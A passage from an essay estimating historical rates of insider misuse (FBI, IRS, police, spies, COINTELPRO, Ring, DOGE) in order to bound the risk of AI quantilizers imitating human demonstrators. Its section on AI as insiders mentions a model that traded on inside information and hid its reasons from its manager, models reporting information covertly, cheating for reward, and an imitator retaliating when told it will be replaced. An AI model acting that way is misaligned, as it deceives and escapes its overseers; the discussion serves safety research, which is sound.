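| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| Other failures, mostly missing approvals | 59 |

A typing error counts as a violation because the FBI has no reason to search for whoever the mistyped name or number belongs to. Nearly half of the 49 searches made without a lawyer's approval took place in the first two months of the requirement, which suggests that people were still learning the rule.

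The 18 searches without enough facts, 0.2 percent of the total, are the closest to misuse, but even these may not have been deliberate. In most of them, the employee had too little evidence linking the search term to the person under investigation, or linking that person to a foreign power. An overconfident investigator could have run such a search by mistake, but someone who wanted to look could also have run it and written down the best excuse available. According to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, the FBI sends possible intentional misconduct to a separate division for investigation. The same document gives a slightly higher compliance rate of 98.9 percent, but neither rate measures how often FBI employees abuse the system on purpose.

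The audit also depended partly on the honesty of the people being audited, because they chose the label for each search. DOJ lawyers looked for mislabelled searches in reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division. Of 10,667 searches labelled as being about foreigners, 64 were about Americans. One employee who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of the mislabelled searches found during the year. Those mistakes look like confusion, but someone could deliberately mislabel a search to avoid the full audit.

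The rules were much less effective a few years earlier. In 2020 and 2021, DOJ lawyers found improper searches for members of Congress and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The donor searches ran in batches, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. The system also included Section 702 data by default, and some employees searched that data without realizing it. HSToday reports that an internal FBI audit after a first round of reforms found 96 percent of searches compliant, a 14 percent improvement on the audit before those reforms.

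The employees were presumably much the same kind of people before and after the reforms, but the reforms required them to choose to include the data, write down a reason and get approval for large batches. Records from either period would be a misleading guide to how the same people would behave in the other.

Stricter rules may also have discouraged employees from making legitimate searches. The number of searches fell for several years, and several FBI and DOJ officials worried that employees were missing threats. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports that the number has since risen from 5,518 to 7,413. It isn't yet clear whether employees will keep following the rules as searches increase, and the inspector general warned that one good year was not enough to show that the problems were over.

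### Why the rates are so far apart

The highest rate in the following table is about a thousand times the lowest, although the table mixes two different units.

| Group and measure | Count | Out of | How the cases came to light | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS, investigated cases | 1,028 | about 530,000 user-years | Reports, complaints and log analysis | 1.9 per 1,000 user-years |
| IRS, substantiated cases | about 280 (estimate) | about 530,000 user-years | IRS decisions after investigation | 0.5 per 1,000 user-years |
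| NSA, substantiated cases | 12 | unknown number of users over 10.7 years | Mostly admissions, polygraphs and log reviews | No rate; about 1 case a year |
| Minnesota police, documented misusers | 88 | about 11,000 users for a year | State inquiries and employers' investigations | 8 per 1,000 user-years |
| Minnesota police, users with questionable searches | more than 5,500 | about 11,000 users for a year | Patterns in search logs | more than 500 per 1,000 user-years (suspected only) |
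| FBI, searches that broke any rule | 127 | 9,089 searches | Review of every labelled search | 14 per 1,000 searches |
| FBI, searches without enough facts | 18 | 9,089 searches | Review of every labelled search | 2 per 1,000 searches |

The comparison between the FBI and Minnesota's police depends heavily on whether misuse is counted per person or per search. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data during the year. If a different person made each of the 18 unjustified searches, the FBI's rate would be 7 to 12 people per 1,000 user-years, close to the 8 per 1,000 documented in Minnesota. But if each of Minnesota's 88 misusers made only one improper search, the rate there would be 1 in 43,000 searches, and the FBI's rate of about 1 in 500 would be roughly 85 times higher.

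The rate per search is closer to what a designer needs, because the quantilizer's guarantee applies to each choice it makes. With q = 1/100, its chance of making an improper search would be at most about 1 in 430 using the Minnesota rate and about 1 in 5 using the FBI rate. Most improper searches would be far from catastrophic. The two bounds differ mainly because DOJ lawyers examined every labelled search and Minnesota officials examined very few. A designer who picked the group with the lower recorded rate might be picking the group whose searches had not been checked closely.

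The rates also depend on what each audit counted as misuse. The NSA's inspector general counted only intentional misuse and the IRS figures cover wilful access, but the FBI review also counted typing errors. Removing the typing errors lowers the FBI's rate from 14 to 10 per 1,000 searches, and counting only searches made without enough facts to justify them lowers it to 2. Counting only deliberate abuse would probably lower it further, but nobody can determine an employee's motives from a search log.

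The groups also worked under different conditions. Until the reforms, Minnesota police could log in to the driver database from any computer with internet access, and sworn officers didn't have to take the training on its use. IRS employees were suspended or dismissed in about three-quarters of substantiated cases. These differences may partly explain why the recorded rate in Minnesota was about 16 times the substantiated rate at the IRS. But the audits also differed in who looked for misuse and what they counted, so the data don't show how much of the gap came from working conditions.

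Even a correct count of offenders would understate the number of offences, because some people offend repeatedly, as in the hospital email trial. For example, the NSA employee who monitored nine women's phone numbers for five years counts as one case.

Closer monitoring can only partly close the gap between recorded and suspected misuse. A supervisor can see from a log that an officer looked up a woman at 2 a.m., and can check whether the officer was on duty and working on a case that involved her. Requiring a written reason, as the FBI now does, gives the supervisor something else to check. But an officer who has both a real case and a private motive can enter a true reason that doesn't reveal the motive.

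## Insiders who stole, sabotaged or spied

Most of the known misuse in those audits was snooping. Insiders who steal trade secrets, destroy data or work for a foreign power do far more harm, but they are so rare that researchers usually start with offenders who were caught, rather than following a group of people with access and counting how many offend.

### Counting cases without counting people

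CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has collected insider cases since 2001. The seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) acknowledges that a collection of insider cases can't include people who were never caught. The statistics in the institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) also leave out cases that ended in dismissal or an out-of-court settlement, outcomes an embarrassed employer may well prefer.

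The most common source of stress in CERT's cases was losing a job, which came up in 375 incidents. Resignation came up in 245, and a change of position within the organisation in only 55. This suggests that the end of a job is a dangerous time, but an employer can't use these counts to estimate how likely a dismissed worker is to retaliate. Millions of people lose their jobs every year, and CERT's cases don't include those who did nothing in response.

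Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 22,624 breaches, meaning incidents in which data reached someone who shouldn't have had it. In 766 of them, or 3.4 percent, someone deliberately misused their access. Two years earlier, Verizon's *Privilege Misuse* counted 854 such breaches, about 8 percent of that year's total.

The number of misuse breaches therefore fell by a tenth, while their share fell by more than half, mainly because the total number of breaches roughly doubled. If breaches by outside hackers doubled, the share caused by employees would fall by about half even if employees behaved as before. Neither figure shows how often people with access cause harm, because nobody knows how many people had access at the organisations that suffered these breaches. Verizon adds that some of the decline may be due to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well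 they detect malicious insiders.

The mix of motives changed too. In the 2024 figures, 88 percent of misuse breaches had a financial motive. In 2026 only 33 percent did, and 60 percent were for convenience, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. The shift probably reflects differences in the kinds of cases Verizon's contributors reported, more than a change in employees' motives over two years.

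*Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher figure, which is measured as a share of people. The security company DTEX estimates that 15 percent of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property. DTEX sells tools for detecting insiders, so it benefits from a high number, and the figure depends heavily on how "sensitive" is defined. But if the estimate is even roughly right, hardly any of these thefts reach a court or a breach report.

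### Spies and the people who handle nuclear weapons

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Herbig wrote it for a US defence research centre but relied on public sources. Sixty-seven of the offenders began after 1989, or about 2.6 a year.

The government tracks who holds a security clearance, which allows a rough estimate of the rate of offending. The number of holders has varied by millions. If it averaged 3 million, there were 78 million clearance-years between 1990 and 2015, and about one known offender for every 1.2 million of them. That rate is about 600 times lower than the rate of substantiated record snooping at the US tax agency.

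The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 67 never held a clearance, and the total includes people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, so the rate of spying among people with clearances is lower. But the estimate also misses spies who haven't been caught. John Walker, a Navy radioman, sold secrets for nearly 20 years before his arrest in 1985. Anyone who started in 2005 and avoided detection for as long would be missing from Herbig's list.

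Even a rate this low could be a problem for a fast system. If each clearance holder completes 2,000 tasks a year and each spy commits just one harmful act, that is one harmful act in 2.4 billion tasks. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 could raise the rate to 1 in 24 million, so at a million tasks a day it might commit an act of espionage every 24 days. Real spies usually pass information more than once, which would make the figure worse, and they all did so despite the risk of prison.

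The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which screens and monitors people who work with nuclear weapons, provides a better count of how many people had access. Commanders must remove anyone whose reliability is in doubt. According to Defense Department figures, the program covered about 120,000 people in the mid-1970s and removed about 5,000 a year, or roughly 4 percent.

Commanders removed these 5,000 people for drug and alcohol abuse, negligence, poor attitude, mental illness and criminal convictions, and most of those removed probably never considered misusing a weapon. The removal rate also depends on how strict the rules are. A commander who tolerates heavy drinking will remove fewer people, which makes the unit look more reliable.

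The removals are still informative because everyone in the programme had already passed a screening. If 4 percent of those remaining became unsuitable each year, about a third of the original group would be gone after ten years. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, likewise reports that most known insiders turned harmful only after they had joined. Choosing demonstrators carefully would therefore select people who were reliable at the time. The nuclear programme can remove someone who starts drinking, but a demonstrator who became unreliable would stay in place if there were no checks.

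### Why colleagues miss the signs

*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* attributes most failures to prevent or detect insider incidents to human behaviour rather than technology. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, explained several of these failures in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). Managers tend to assume serious betrayal happens only in other organisations. They rely too heavily on background checks, and they don't plan for insiders who know the security measures or work together.

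Bunn and Sagan also argue that people often see warning signs and fail to act on them. A colleague may not want to ruin someone's career over a suspicion, and a supervisor may find it easier to pass a difficult employee to another unit. Before the Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, his superiors had seen alarming behaviour and still written favourable evaluations.

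Three cases show how differently this can go.

Charles Littlejohn worked for a contractor to the IRS and could search its tax data. He took President Trump's returns and later those of thousands of very wealthy Americans, and gave them to news organisations. His motive was political, and prosecutors said he had sought the job to get the returns. There were few outward warning signs, partly because he wrote broad searches that wouldn't attract attention. The thefts began in 2018, but the public learned of the larger one only in June 2021, when a news outlet began publishing stories based on the data, which TIGTA's *Access to and Safeguarding Federal Tax Information* (2024) describes as covering more than 15 years. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in January 2024. IRS contractors generally need a favourable background check before they get access to sensitive systems, but a check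 of someone's past is unlikely to reveal a plan like this one.

**The deleted databases.** In February 2025 a company that hosted data for US government agencies fired twin brothers during an online meeting. According to the federal indictment, the company had cut off only one brother's access, and within minutes the other began deleting databases, apparently for revenge. By the end of the day about 96 were gone, some of which held investigative files and records of freedom-of-information requests. The indictment also says that he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. There had been a clear warning sign, since both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes that included hacking the State Department. The damage was obvious almost at once, but prosecutors did not announce charges until December.

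Organizations often fail to close former workers' accounts. In July 2023, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that 279 people who no longer worked for the IRS could still use at least one of its sensitive systems.

**The anthrax letters.** In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died, 17 others fell ill, and decontamination cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The FBI first pursued another scientist, who later won a settlement worth millions, and took about seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory. He was in charge of a flask of spores that the FBI identified as the source. Investigators suggested that he wanted to revive support for a troubled anthrax vaccine. Ivins had written to a colleague about his paranoid thoughts and told a counsellor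 about a plan to poison someone, but he kept his job and his access.

Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and some of Ivins's colleagues never accepted the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, a trusted insider whose job was to defend against biological attacks carried out the worst one in modern American history.

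### A few cases do most of the damage

Damage can vary enormously even among ordinary corporate cases. The Software Engineering Institute describes a systems administrator who lost a job on a Friday and spent the weekend disabling a government agency's server through a secret account. The agency's systems were down for 12 hours, and the loss was $60,000. In another case, an employee of a document-copying firm who was overwhelmed with work informally brought in a relative to help. The relative posted a technology company's trade secrets online, which cost about $25 million, roughly 400 times the loss in the first case.

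Averages can mislead when losses vary this much. Suppose that one in every 1,000 insider incidents costs $1 billion and the rest cost $60,000 each. The average is then about $1.06 million, and the $1 billion incidents account for 94 percent of total losses. A researcher who studied 300 incidents at random would have a 74 percent chance of finding no $1 billion incident, and would then estimate the average at $60,000, about one-eighteenth of the true figure.

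This is a serious problem for quantilizers because their guarantee caps their expected cost at a multiple of the demonstrator's. Someone who measured only common harms could count incidents perfectly and still badly underestimate the demonstrator's expected cost.

A long period without any disaster does provide some evidence. If each user-year carries a probability p of a disaster, the chance of getting through n user-years without one is

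(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If n user-years pass without sabotage, an observer can rule out rates above about 3/n per user-year with 95 percent confidence, but can't rule out lower ones. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because at a rate of 3/n, the chance of seeing no sabotage is about 5 percent. A company whose 1,000 administrators have worked for ten years without sabotage has 10,000 such user-years, and the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,300. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the company would need another 290 years without sabotage.

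The rule holds only if someone would have noticed any disaster. If only half of all cases come to light, the limit doubles to 6/n. This correction matters a great deal for espionage, which can go undetected, but little for a deleted database, which people would soon notice.

The rule also applies only to the conditions under which people were observed. Nobody is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon. If 100,000 people had access for 15 years, that would be 1.5 million person-years without a known theft, and the rule would give an upper limit of 1 theft per 500,000 person-years. But nobody was supposed to be alone with a weapon, many weapons had coded locks, and commanders were removing thousands of people a year. The figure reflects both the people and these safeguards, and nobody can separate their effects.

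A single large leak also gives only a rough estimate of how often such leaks happen. Littlejohn's is the only known leak of its size in the roughly 530,000 user-years of IRS access between late 2017 and mid-2023. That gives a rate of 1 per 530,000 user-years, but a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 1 in 21 million to 1 in 95,000, about a 220-fold range.

### Personnel security for AI systems

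Several writers have recently proposed treating AI systems as possible insiders. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". They divide personnel security into measures before an organisation trusts someone, such as vetting, and measures afterwards, such as monitoring. To vet a model, an organisation could use a document describing its purpose and test results as a kind of CV, and might treat its training data a little like a job applicant's associates.

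Many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them, even for humans. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour. Tests of AI "personality" have given mixed results.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, call the risk from AI models in government "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. They point out that official definitions of insider risk include unintentional harm, so a model can qualify without malice or any human motive. But many existing rules apply only to a "person" or to "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models adversarially, monitor them continuously and decide in advance what behaviour would make a model lose its access, which is close to what the nuclear programme does with people.

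The comparison works well for access and damage but less well for deterrence. A clerk who leaks a file may go to prison, but Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable. They propose deterring the outsiders who might try to plant or manipulate one.

Writers are most cautious about motive. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces a traditional list of spies' motives (money, ideology, coercion and ego) to a former KGB major. Among the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1989, money was a motive for 28 percent, down from 45 percent in the 1980s, and divided loyalties came second at 22 percent. Sixty-eight percent received no payment.

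None of the writers on AI suggests that a model wants to be rich. The closest parallel in Martin and Mercer is an experiment in which a language model, told to make money for a company, traded on inside information and hid its reasons from its manager. Profit was the company's goal, so a better comparison may be an employee who breaks the law to meet a target.

Coercion has a clearer counterpart in AI models, because an outsider can plant instructions that turn a model against its operator. Among humans, vulnerability to coercion may be fairly common. One of Verizon's data contributors found that about 1 in 500 employees had used a work computer to open material that could expose them to blackmail, such as extremist content. Ideology might correspond to the values a model acquires in training. Pistillo and colleagues point to tests in which models tried to report information covertly, much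 as a human whistleblower might.

Grievance is the motive most doubtful in AI systems. Martin and Mercer say that AI systems don't take out grievances on a manager, though they compare a model that goes wrong after new data or altered instructions to an employee who becomes disaffected. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by listing different things under "motive" for employees and models. For employees at AI companies, they list grievances, ideology and work for foreign governments, and ask for records of vetting and security violations. For models, they ask how the system behaves when it seems to have a chance to do harm unobserved, and whether it has cheated to earn reward.

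A system built to imitate people may be an exception, because it could act on a grievance without having one. Dismissal is the most common stressor in CERT's files. If some of the people it imitates would delete a database when they learned they had lost their jobs, an accurate imitator would have some chance of doing the same when its operator announced plans to replace it.

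## Agencies and companies that gave broad access with weak oversight

Most of the insiders who stole, sabotaged or spied knew that their employers would object. In other cases, an organisation gives a whole group wide access, drops the usual checks, and sometimes asks the group to do harm. These cases are closer to the position of an AI system, which would also get its access and instructions from an organisation.

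### The FBI under Hoover

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972. Its agents could recruit informants, tap telephones and open letters, and for most of that time neither Congress nor the courts looked closely at how they used these powers. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and reported in 1976.

COINTELPRO was a series of secret FBI operations to disrupt political groups inside the United States. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) covers five groups of targets, which the FBI added one at a time: the Communist Party in 1956, the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, Black nationalists in 1967 and the student New Left in 1968. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and set rival groups against each other. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther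 King Jr. recordings from bugged hotel rooms, along with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

Agents needed permission from headquarters for each operation, and headquarters approved 2,370 of 3,247 proposals. This was a partial check, but the reviewers mostly cared whether an operation would work and whether it might embarrass the FBI. If the FBI had about 7,000 agents on average over those 15 years, it carried out roughly 23 operations per 1,000 agent-years, about 45 times the rate of substantiated snooping at the IRS. The comparison is very rough, because running a covert operation is a different kind of act from looking at a neighbour's tax return, and most agents never worked on COINTELPRO.

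The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that intelligence officials often didn't consider whether their programmes were legal. At other times they deliberately disregarded the law because they believed it didn't apply to work for "national security". William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence division, testified that he had never heard anyone, including himself, ask whether an operation was lawful or ethical. The committee also found that agencies investigated many people not suspected of a crime, and regularly collected personal and political information that served no legitimate purpose.

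Broad enough access to information can weaken the oversight that is supposed to limit it. Hoover kept damaging material on public figures, including members of Congress, in his own office at the FBI. Historians disagree about how far he used his files to threaten people, but a senator who suspected that Hoover had a file on him had a good reason not to investigate the FBI. Presidents of both parties also used the FBI for political ends. Lyndon Johnson, for example, had it search its files for information on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964.

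Few people seem to have objected openly. In 1969 the FBI's San Francisco office argued against attacking the Black Panthers' free breakfasts for children, and headquarters replied that the office had missed the point. In 1970 Hoover opposed a White House plan to expand burglaries and mail opening, apparently in part because he feared exposure.

COINTELPRO came to light because activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent the files they stole to newspapers. According to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, Hoover declared the centralised programme over within the year, but said the FBI would decide on future operations case by case. Lawsuits later forced the release of more documents.

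The Church Committee unanimously concluded that the problems of the intelligence agencies as a whole were not the product of any single "administration, party, or man". But Hoover chose and promoted the FBI's senior staff for 48 years, so its record can't show how the same agents would have behaved under someone else.

### Company staff who could see customers' data

In November 2014, news reports described "God View", a tool that let Uber staff see riders' personal information and track them in an aerial view. Uber responded that access to this data was strictly limited and closely monitored by specialists. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later accused Uber of misleading the public.

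According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Uber built an automated monitoring system in December 2014 that could not handle its thousands of workers, and stopped using it in about August 2015. From then until May 2016, Uber did not follow up promptly on alerts about possible misuse. For roughly the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of a few prominent insiders, such as executives. It monitored access to other people's data only if an employee reported a colleague.

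Ward Spangenberg, a former Uber investigator, swore in a court declaration that employees could track politicians, celebrities and their own ex-partners (reported by 9to5Mac). The FTC did not document any individual case of snooping. Spangenberg claimed that Uber fired him after he repeatedly warned it about privacy violations. Uber told him that he had broken company policies, for example by rebuilding his laptop from scratch (Fortune, 2016). Uber acknowledged firing about ten people for breaking its rules, but an employee told Fortune that only certain teams could see customer data and that the company logged their access. Uber's settlement with the FTC requires an independent privacy audit every two years for 20 years.

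The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that until September 2017 every employee of Ring, which sells home security cameras, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos. Many customers had put cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring's handbook banned misuse, but until July 2017 nothing stopped staff from downloading any video they liked.

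According to the FTC, one Ring employee watched thousands of videos belonging to at least 81 women between June and August 2017, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A female colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor didn't take the report seriously until noticing that the man was watching only "pretty girls". Ring then fired him and restricted access for customer service staff, but hundreds of other workers kept their access. In January 2018, another male employee spied on a female colleague.

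The FTC describes five people who misused their access or tried to get around the limits on it, and Ring learned of all five because somebody reported them. Before February 2019, Ring had no reliable way of finding others. If about 1,000 people had access for two years, which is only a guess, the recorded rate would be 2.5 offenders per 1,000 user-years. That is higher than the rate of investigated cases at the IRS and lower than the rate of documented misuse among Minnesota's police, even though both groups faced stronger checks. A company that removes its checks may record an ordinary amount of misuse because more people misbehave but a smaller share of them get caught.

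Ring (2023) denied breaking the law. It said that the FTC had mischaracterised its security practices and that it had fixed the problems well before the FTC began its inquiry. Ring and the FTC settled the case, so no court decided who was right. The proposed order required Ring to pay $5.8 million and delete any algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for "Egregious Violations of Users' Privacy"* (2023).

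### DOGE at the Treasury and Social Security

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order. The order required agencies to set up DOGE teams and give DOGE full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and computer systems.

The government argues that nobody can find waste and fraud or modernise old software without seeing the data. Its lawyers also argue that the agencies' own staff already use these records, so people are no worse off if a different group of government employees sees them. The payment systems did need attention. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) found that in two months one system had made more than 560,000 payments, worth about $23 billion, with obviously invalid taxpayer numbers.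 Many of these payments may have been legitimate, but nobody could check whether the recipients owed the government money.

At the Treasury, two DOGE employees had access to the systems that pay most of the government's bills. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports that one of them, "employee B", could view and copy data in three systems for about a week, until resigning on 6 February 2025. An administrator also mistakenly gave employee B the power to change and delete payment data in one system. Staff corrected the error within a day, and GAO found no sign that employee B had changed or deleted anything.

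Employee A had no account but could ask staff to open any payment system and show its contents. No log connected these requests to employee A, and the Treasury's payments bureau can't list everything the employee saw. Employee A also held the delegated duties of the fiscal assistant secretary, who oversees the bureau, so its staff would have found it awkward to refuse. David Lebryk, the career official who had overseen the payment systems, retired at the end of January 2025 after reportedly resisting DOGE's request for access.

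The confirmed breach was fairly small. On 30 January, employee B emailed a spreadsheet with names and payment amounts for more than 350 people to two DOGE staff at another agency, without permission. The bureau discovered this only when it examined the employee's laptop after employee B resigned. It considered the risk low because the file held no addresses or Social Security numbers. The *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026) describes the inspector general's audit as corroborating GAO's findings. The Treasury Office of Inspector General adds that the employee had protected the file with a password but had not encrypted it properly.

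GAO found that the bureau had fully applied only five of 14 security controls to employee B, while the inspector general judged the bureau's access controls generally adequate. Both could be right, because the bureau seems to have relaxed its checks for the person who most needed them. The inspector general found that staff had followed the rules on granting and removing access for 19 of 20 users. The exception was apparently employee B, who skipped the normal onboarding and didn't sign the rules before getting access.

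The dispute at the Social Security Administration (SSA) is more serious. SSA holds bank details, medical histories and other information about nearly everyone in the country. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), career officials resigned in a standoff over DOGE's demands for access, and a new acting head then granted it. Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025) describes an earlier ruling, which found that DOGE could see more than anyone at SSA except a few of its most trusted employees.

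Two unions and a retirees' group sued, and on 20 March 2025 a judge temporarily blocked the access. The government told the court it had complied. In January 2026 it corrected that account in a notice, which the plaintiffs forwarded to the appeals court (Swift, 2026, *AFSCME v. SSA*).

| Date in 2025 | What the government acknowledges | What it has not established |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A DOGE team member emailed a locked file to another department and copied in a senior DOGE adviser. SSA believes it held about 1,000 people's names and addresses. | Exactly what the file held, and whether the adviser had the password |
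| 7 to 17 March | Team members shared data through an outside server that SSA had not approved. | What they shared, and whether it is still there |
| 24 March | A team member searched personal records after the judge had blocked access. | Why the searches took place |
| 24 March | A team member sent a signed "Voter Data Agreement" to a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. | Whether the group asked for SSA data to match against voter rolls |
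| 9 April to 11 June | A team member had a call-centre account that could show personal information. | Whether anyone used it to see any |

Bisignano (2026), who became SSA's commissioner in May 2025, told the Senate that an exhaustive search had found no evidence that the political group received any data. He said the agency's former acting chief information officer had signed the agreement, and that this official and others had left. SSA referred the matter to the office that enforces limits on federal employees' political activity.

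Other claims remain allegations. Charles Borges, formerly SSA's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE copied SSA data into a cloud system without independent oversight. The agency denied this, according to *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (2026), from Rep. Larson's office. Whistleblower Network News' *DOJ Court Filing Validates Social Security Whistleblower's Claims* argues that the January notice partly confirms Borges's account, but the notice describes files shared through a different service and doesn't mention the copy he alleged.

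In April 2026 the appeals court cancelled the judge's order, which the Supreme Court had already suspended. Three judges wrote in the lead opinion that the groups had not shown they would suffer harm that money or a later order couldn't repair. They called the government's admissions "alarming" but did not consider them because the admissions came after the order under review. Four other judges relied mainly on the Supreme Court's decision. Government lawyers argued in the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) that the case was over because SSA no longer had a DOGE team, and that the lawsuit had always been about access rather than misuse. Hollander rejected that motion in June in *Order* (2026), leaving in place an earlier order that lets the groups seek evidence from the government.

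Nothing established so far about DOGE is nearly as serious as COINTELPRO. Nobody has shown that its staff altered a payment or used personal records to hurt anyone. The clearest lesson is that the checks were weak, since more than a year later neither agency could say exactly what these few people had seen or shared.

### When the organisation supplies the reason

The Ring employee who watched women in their bedrooms acted on a private desire and presumably knew it was wrong. COINTELPRO's agents were doing their jobs, and many believed they were protecting the country. In the economic model of crime, a person holds back if guilt outweighs the gain. An official purpose can remove almost all the guilt, while a promotion adds to the gain and refusing can bring punishment. In the wallet experiment, people seemed to become more honest when keeping the money would feel more like stealing. This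 safeguard fails if superiors have convinced people that what they are doing is good.

Private misuse is also harder to spot when employees have official reasons to use the same access. A supervisor at Ring dismissed the first report of misuse because engineers had legitimate reasons to watch videos.

Harm done for an official purpose can also grow gradually. The Church Committee, in a passage reprinted by the history website Alpha History, describes "a consistent pattern" of intelligence programmes that started with limited goals and then expanded. An FBI agent who accepted secret operations against communists in 1956 might have refused at the time to use them on student protesters. But by 1968 the FBI had already used them on socialists, the Klan and Black nationalists, so students were one more group. The DOGE team member who signed the voter agreement may have reasoned similarly, since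 looking for fraud among voters can seem a small step from looking for fraud in benefits, but nobody has established the motive.

Refusals may not stop an organisation for long, because it can replace the people who refuse. Suppose nine officials in ten would refuse an improper request. A superior who replaces each one who refuses still has a 65 percent chance of finding a willing official within ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The officials who resigned from SSA did not grant the access, but their successors did. An operator who can repeat a request many times to an imitation of a human has a similar advantage, without having to wait for anyone to resign.

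This kind of harm is a particular problem for a quantilizer. In the earlier example, ten of a million human plans are harmful and the quantilizer keeps the 10,000 most useful. It will probably discard most of the ten if they involve looking up an ex-girlfriend, because that doesn't help with the task, but it may keep them all if they are ruthless ways of doing what the organisation asked. Choosing honest demonstrators would help less than it does against theft, because honest people can do this kind of harm with a clear conscience. Copying a larger group wouldn't help much either if everyone in it had accepted the same justification.

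### Access that caused no known scandal

Investigators examined the FBI, Uber, Ring and DOGE because something had gone wrong or because people feared it would. These cases show that groups with wide access and weak checks can do harm, but not how often they do. A scandal at one agency would look the same whether or not nine others had given similar access without a scandal. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to choose organisations by the access they gave, before knowing how they had behaved.

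The Treasury's ordinary payment staff are the closest documented example of wide access without known abuse. The systems they run paid out more than $6 trillion in fiscal 2025. In the five months it reviewed, the Treasury Office of Inspector General found duplicate payments and other errors but no evidence of fraud. But these staff worked under substantial checks. For most payments, one official at the agency making the payment has to enter it and another has to approve it, and the bureau logs what its own users do. The review also covered only 20 users, or about eight user-years. Even if all of them were known to have behaved perfectly, that would be too little data to rule out serious abuse by one user in three each year.

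SSA's own record is longer. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit wrote that the agency had guarded its data "scrupulously" for decades. But this was a judge's description of the agency's reputation, not an audit finding, and an agency may have a good reputation only because nobody has looked for abuse. The FBI, for example, had wide access and no known programme of abuse in 1970, although it had been running COINTELPRO for 14 years.

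## Rulers without effective constraints

Hoover's agents needed approval from headquarters, and Hoover needed presidents to keep him in office. Some national leaders have answered to nobody who could stop them, so they come closer than any subordinate official to unchecked power over many people. Researchers can also list every national government, including those that killed nobody, which avoids the problem of noticing an agency only after a scandal.

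### How often governments kill civilians

The political scientist R. J. Rummel tried to count every death from "democide", a government's deliberate killing of unarmed people. The term covers genocide, political murder, deadly labour camps and intentional famines, but not deaths in battle. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) used almost 8,200 estimates and concluded that governments killed about 169 million people in this way between 1900 and 1987.

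On average, democratic governments killed 0.01 percent of their population a year, authoritarian governments 0.21 percent and totalitarian governments 0.40 percent. In a country of 10 million people, that would mean about 1,000, 21,000 and 40,000 deaths a year. A few extreme governments raise the averages, especially the Khmer Rouge, which killed about 8 percent of Cambodians a year. The numbers are also very uncertain. Rummel writes that the true death toll could be nearly 360 million, and *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949–87* (2009) argues that predictions of mass killing can change significantly when researchers switch between the two main datasets, one of which measures democide.

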